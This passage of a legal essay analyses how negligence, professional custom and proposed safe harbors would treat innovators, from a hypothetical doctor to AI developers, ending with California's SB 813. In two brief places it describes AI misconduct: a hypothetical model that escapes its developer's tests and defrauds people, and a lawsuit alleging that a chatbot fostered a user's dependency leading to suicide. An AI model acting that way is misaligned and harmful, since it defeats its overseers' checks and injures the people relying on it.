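Parchomovsky and Stein expect unfamiliarity to have the opposite effect, because an injury from a strange device looks like somebody's fault. Selbst's prediction follows more directly from the ordinary rule that the plaintiff has to prove carelessness. But the prediction is weaker for developers than for users, because a developer can run a system on thousands of test cases and measure how often it fails, which makes it harder to argue that the failures were unforeseeable.

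Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a qualified defense of negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is flexible enough for systems with so many uses, and that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

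Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. This resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, but the inference of negligence depends on what the model did, not on whether the developer's precautions were unusual. It should therefore be less dangerous to an unconventional developer than the version Parchomovsky and Stein describe. Custom would probably still have some influence, because people base their expectations on the models they already use.

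Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that courts should judge an occupation by its own customs, as they traditionally judge doctors, if the work requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and serves a vital social function. Choi thought AI development did not yet meet the last condition and so favored strict liability for the time being. Later, Choi argues, courts should defer to professional custom on questions where experts disagree and apply ordinary reasonable care where they agree on basic standards. Choi's judgment about social function may already be out of date, since Ramakrishnan notes that foundation models have started to do the work of programmers, research assistants and customer-service representatives.

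Choi's view of professional custom is almost the opposite of Parchomovsky and Stein's. Choi treats it as the flexible option, which tolerates a range of practices above a minimum level of competence. "Torts and Innovation" argues that it discourages innovation by exposing people who depart from custom to liability. Both views can be right, depending on how settled the field is. If developers use many different methods, a custom standard protects most of them, although someone trying a method that nobody else accepts could still be held liable. As the field converges, the range of protected methods narrows and the standard becomes more like the one Parchomovsky and Stein criticize.

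Strict liability would make custom irrelevant, but it could still penalize a safer AI system if its human competitors remained under negligence. Suppose human advisers harm 5 of every 100 clients and have to pay for only 1 of them, because the other 4 can't prove negligence. An AI service under strict liability harms 2 of every 100 and has to pay for both. The AI service pays twice as much despite causing less than half as much harm. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that the best liability rules for AI will vary. That seems reasonable for AI systems that do different things, but rules that differ between direct competitors can discourage the safer one.

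### Safety practices as a new custom

AI developers may now be creating a custom. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds industry standards emerging around risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It argues that these standards give other companies a baseline to follow. It doesn't report how many developers meet that baseline, which a plaintiff would need to know to prove a custom. The leading American framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary, and Choi notes that it is not even a checklist. It would therefore be hard to show that a developer had departed from it.

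Following these practices would not guarantee protection either. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies *The T. J. Hooper* to AI and concludes that custom can't override reasonable practice. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of reported cases about technologies from railroads to digital platforms. They found that complying with a standard almost never decides a case, and that failing to comply is rarely enough to lose one. A standard's effect depends on whether it covers the risk that caused the injury, reflects what people knew at the time, and is presented by a reliable expert. The survey covered relatively few cases, but the pattern matches the general rule for industry custom.

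Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards in the same way, as evidence and not as a safe harbor. Standards usually come late in a technology's life and reflect years of experience with accidents, but organizations are writing AI standards before anyone has that experience. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that follows certain official standards will nevertheless be presumed to comply with the Act. An American jury could still find the same developer careless in a negligence case.

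A developer that departed from the emerging practices would probably be penalized if it simply left out an inexpensive test that its competitors run, but that penalty would not harm innovation. The practices are also so general that a better method, such as a new kind of red-teaming, usually counts as a way of following them. Parchomovsky and Stein's problem would arise if the custom became more specific, for example if most developers used human testers and one replaced them with automated tests that found more faults. Under the Restatement, the departure would count against the developer only if it increased risk. But a developer with no accident record could not point to a lower injury rate, as Jane can, and would have to persuade a jury that finding more faults in tests means fewer injuries in use.

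Courts have not yet settled such questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that her son's dependency on a role-playing chatbot led to his suicide. Fathom, an organization that writes about AI governance, reports that the federal court let her negligence claim proceed because she alleged that the developers knew of the risks and released the product anyway. The court was ruling on motions to dismiss, so it assumed that her allegations were true. It did not decide which precautions were reasonable or compare the company with its competitors. Ramakrishnan lists several similar suits filed in 2025 against Character Technologies and OpenAI.

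Emphasizing what developers knew could give them a reason not to look for risks, even if courts ignore custom. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since plaintiffs can use what they find. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that developers who have safety logs and risk assessments have a duty to act on them whatever the industry custom, just as the tugboat owners should have used radios. This approach could make the problem worse, because a developer that studies its models unusually closely would have more duties than one that doesn't.

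The tugboat case also suggests a partial answer. The tugboat's owner was at fault for lacking a working radio, so a court could similarly find a developer at fault for not running an affordable test. But the plaintiff would have to show what the test would have revealed, which is hard when nobody has studied the risk. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law can't solve this problem alone and that regulators or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

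## Two reforms and their counterparts in AI liability proposals

Parchomovsky and Stein offer two ways to remove the penalty for departing from custom. The first, "equalizing down", would end custom's privileged status and judge all conduct by its costs and benefits. The second, "equalizing up", is for readers who find that too drastic. It would keep the custom rules but give selected innovations the same status as custom. Both would help an innovator like Jane, and they differ mainly in how they treat doctors who keep using the older, more dangerous treatment.

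### Who decides, and what a defendant gains

Under equalizing down, judges and juries would still decide cases, comparing what the defendant did with the alternatives available at the time, using evidence of injury rates and costs. Ordinary negligence and product design law already come close to this, so the biggest change would be in states that still judge doctors by custom. There, Jane could defend herself by proving that her method injures fewer people, and a doctor who used the customary treatment could no longer win just by proving that colleagues use it.

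Equalizing up requires someone to choose which innovations to protect. Bexis wrote on a drug and device law blog in 2008 that Parchomovsky and Stein would give this job to special boards of industry experts. A board could presumably decide before anyone was injured, so a doctor would know in advance whether a new method was protected.

How much a board's approval helps a defendant depends on the weight that area of law gives to custom. Where following custom is a complete defense to malpractice, approval would give Jane a complete defense. For a toolmaker, following custom is only evidence of reasonable care, so approval would also be only evidence, and a jury could still find the tool's design unreasonable.

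### Jane's method under each reform

The table shows a doctor's expected liability per patient, again valuing an injury at $1 million and assuming doctors perform both treatments carefully. The first row is Parchomovsky and Stein's worst case.

| Rule | Customary treatment (injures 5%) | Jane's method (injures 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Custom rules, worst case | $0 | $20,000 |
| Equalizing down | Up to $50,000 | $0 |
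| Equalizing up | $0 | $0 |

Under equalizing down, a doctor who knows or should know about Jane's method is negligent to use the customary treatment, because Jane's method is safer and costs no more. Jane owes nothing for the 2% of patients she injures, because no safer method was available. A doctor could therefore save up to $50,000 per patient by switching to Jane's method, which is more than the $30,000 of harm the switch prevents.

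The figure is "up to" $50,000 because an injured patient also has to prove causation, normally by showing that Jane's method would probably have spared her. Suppose the customary treatment injures five patients in every hundred, and Jane's method would injure only two of those five. Her method would spare the other three, or 60%, so each of the five could show that it would probably have spared her. If Jane's method would injure three of the five, it would spare only 40%, and none of them could prove causation under the usual rule. The doctor could then go on injuring two extra patients in every hundred without paying, except in states that compensate people for a lost chance of a better result. Causation is much easier to prove if the two methods tend to injure different patients.

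The causation requirement also weakens the original example. If Jane's injured patients would have suffered the same injury under the customary treatment, her departure from custom didn't cause it, and she should win even under the custom rules. The worst case for her arises only if her method injures people who would have been unharmed under the customary treatment, or if courts get causation wrong.

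Under equalizing up, neither doctor pays damages. Jane no longer has a reason to wait for others to adopt her method first, but doctors who use the customary treatment have no legal reason to change, though they may change anyway because they want to injure fewer patients. Inventors would get no reward from tort law for making a treatment safer. In Galasso and Luo's model, setting both liability costs to zero leaves only the difference in profits to motivate research. The missing reward for safety seems a bigger weakness than any in equalizing down, at least if the aim is fewer injuries and not just more innovation.

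Both reforms also leave Jane's injured patients without compensation. Under the custom rules, they would have received it in the worst case for her. Going uncompensated is the normal result when a defendant took reasonable care. Equalizing up leaves patients injured by the customary treatment without compensation too.

### Predictability, data and expert boards

Parchomovsky and Stein accept that custom makes facts easier to establish, protects defendants from jurors' whims and biases, and keeps decisions more consistent. But they argue that these benefits can't exceed the total social value of all tort suits, while the value of innovation is "virtually limitless", since a single medical innovation may save thousands of lives.

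The reply is based on the value of all innovation, but only the innovations that the custom rules prevent are relevant. Parchomovsky and Stein concede that large improvements will probably appear despite those rules, so a treatment that saves thousands of lives is among the innovations the rules are least likely to prevent. Less predictable verdicts could also hurt innovators, because a jury that is free to weigh costs and benefits can misjudge them, especially for a method with a short record.

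Bexis objected that tort law is supposed to look backward, since that is what "due care" means. But under equalizing down, a court could still look back at what the defendant knew without asking what its competitors did. Bexis's other objection, that following an industry's custom should be a defense where the government dictates it, is stronger, because a firm that had no legal alternative didn't choose custom over something safer.

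In practice, courts also often lack data. Laakmann (2015), in *When Should Physicians Be Liable for Innovation?*, rejects cost-benefit review of medical treatments for this reason. Geistfeld questions this in his Jotwell review of her article, pointing to product liability, where courts already weigh risks and benefits. But a manufacturer can test a design before selling it, while a doctor with a new technique may have treated only a few dozen patients. A trial would need about 600 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between injury rates of 5% and 2% at the usual level of statistical significance. Equalizing down would do little for Jane until someone had run such a trial.

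A board of experts could ask for the trial and would probably understand it better than a jury. But experts from an industry often have a stake in its conventional products, and they would be deciding which of their competitors' inventions deserve protection. Even an honest board would take time, and meanwhile jurors might treat the lack of approval as a warning. An innovation that the board hadn't reviewed could then end up worse off than it is now.

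### Laakmann's medical judgment rule

Laakmann would have courts examine how the doctor reached the decision, which avoids both the board and the jury's cost-benefit comparison. Her "medical judgment rule" adapts the business judgment rule, which stops courts from second-guessing company directors who made an informed decision in good faith. As Geistfeld describes it, a doctor would first have to consider the general data and customary practice in light of the patient's needs and preferences, then share all the material information and agree with the patient that departing from custom was justified. A doctor who did both would be immune from liability for the choice of treatment. Under current law, a patient's informed consent to an innovative treatment doesn't give the doctor this immunity.

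This protects departures from custom directly, and Jane could rely on it with any patient who heard the two injury rates and chose her method. The rule fits her specialty poorly, though, because people who have just been in a car accident may be in no condition to discuss treatments. Laakmann also limits the patient's choice to "clinically acceptable alternatives", so someone has to decide whether a new method qualifies. If that depends on what other doctors accept, the rule still relies on custom.

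Geistfeld thinks Laakmann is less clear about whether the rule would give patients new grounds to sue. If it wouldn't, doctors who stay with a worse customary treatment would face no more pressure than under equalizing up.

He himself suggests that existing doctrine may be enough, because a doctor could use Morris's argument about unusual circumstances to defend a departure from custom, and a patient could use it to sue a doctor who followed custom when her condition called for something else. Unlike equalizing up, the argument would therefore put some pressure on doctors who follow custom, and it wouldn't require a new statute. But it wouldn't help Jane, whose method is better for the usual patient.

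### Ball's safe harbors for AI developers

Several AI proposals rely on a safe harbor, and its effect on innovation depends on the conditions for qualifying. A safe harbor that protected Jane only if she used the customary treatment would make her problem worse. One that required an injury rate of 5% or less would protect her and anyone else with a better method.

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, considered a simple version in his essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Companies or a standards body would set best practices for security and risk mitigation, and a company that met them would in effect have a safe harbor from liability. A startup with a better idea could ignore these practices and rely on insurance to cover any remaining harm. Ball says the approach would "allow, if not necessarily encourage" this, which he considers an advantage over a formal regulator.

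By Parchomovsky and Stein's reasoning, exempting AI companies from liability when they follow best practices would discourage innovation. Those companies would pay nothing for the harm they caused, while a startup that departed from the practices would have to pay for insurance. AI developers would get roughly the rule that traditionally protects doctors. Injured people would also be worse off. A reader of the essay objected that shielding a careless developer leaves the loss with a bystander who could have done much less to prevent it.

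Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more elaborate plan. A government commission would license competing private organizations to write safety standards and conduct yearly audits of developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable if a model escaped from the developer's own tests and defrauded people.

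Competition among certifiers gives an unconventional developer a better chance of approval than a single set of best practices would. If one certifier insisted on human testers, another could accept automated tests that found more faults. The plan would then work like equalizing up with several boards instead of one. But a developer whose method no certifier accepted would have to compete with rivals who were immune from liability.

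Certifiers might also be too cautious. The commission could revoke the license of a certifier it found negligent, and every developer that certifier covered would lose its protection. Ball includes this penalty so that developers won't all choose the most lenient certifier. But it also gives certifiers a reason to turn away unfamiliar methods, since they could lose their license by approving one that fails and would lose only one customer by refusing one that would have worked. Ball lists "undue risk aversion" among the ways the system could fail. To limit capture by the industry, he suggests making certifiers' staff sell their financial interests in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience.

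Ball's blog post *Putting Private Governance into Action* describes a broader safe harbor that covers all tort liability in a state. One reader replied that developers need an incentive based on outcomes as well as on process, because regulations can't cover every risk. The objection also applies, less strongly, to the narrower safe harbor. Once a developer has its certificate, tort law gives it little reason to guard against misuse any better than the standard requires, which is the same weakness that equalizing up has.

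Ball mentions limiting the safe harbor to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, as one possible remedy. *Liability for misuse of models*, a response published on LessWrong, argues that a threshold is necessary and should be much lower. It suggests starting at roughly $48 million to $71 million, which is two to three times the median of $23.8 million among verdicts above $10 million. It would also require developers to carry insurance, and certifiers to put up their own capital and publish their test methods and results.

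Insurance could help an unconventional developer, because an insurer cares about expected losses rather than whether competitors work the same way. But an insurer with no claims history for a new method might still charge more to cover it.

### California's SB 813

California considered a similar safe harbor and then dropped it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the first detailed version of the bill, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have given developers "civil immunity" for harm caused by AI that a private organization had certified. The attorney general would have designated the certifiers. LegiPlex describes the immunity as an affirmative defense, available if the AI was certified at the time of the injury. This would have rewarded conformity to the certifiers' standards and left other developers exposed to liability, much as the custom rules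 do.

By May 2025 the defense had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813*, 2025). A plaintiff suing for negligence normally has to prove carelessness, so the presumption might have added little beyond its effect on jurors. The bill stalled in committee that month and returned in January 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

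The June 2026 version proposed something closer to an expert board. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a state commission would have published minimum standards for complying with state law, along with "advanced safety standards" that reflected emerging best practices. Independent experts could have submitted new advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. This would have given people who invented better safety practices a way to get them officially recognized, but the committee's summary lists no liability defense for developers who met the standards. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, though Ball has said he had no part in drafting any legislation.

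The governor signed a much weaker bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the advanced standards and the procedure for submitting them. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating qualified auditors, but developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

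This is close to the ordinary rule for custom. It avoids the subsidy that immunity would have created, but it doesn't give unconventional developers the protection of equalizing up. Under the law, a developer isn't liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard, so a plaintiff could still try to use the failure as one piece of evidence among others. The audit provision also refers to performing an audit, not passing one, so a plaintiff might use a critical audit against the developer that paid for it, which is a reason not to commission one.

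The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned that, under an earlier version of the bill, lawmakers could prematurely create expectations about what the rules should be. The final law partly addresses this by directing the agency to revise its criteria as technology and best practices change. Whether an unusual safety method can get a favorable audit will depend on standards the agency has yet to identify.
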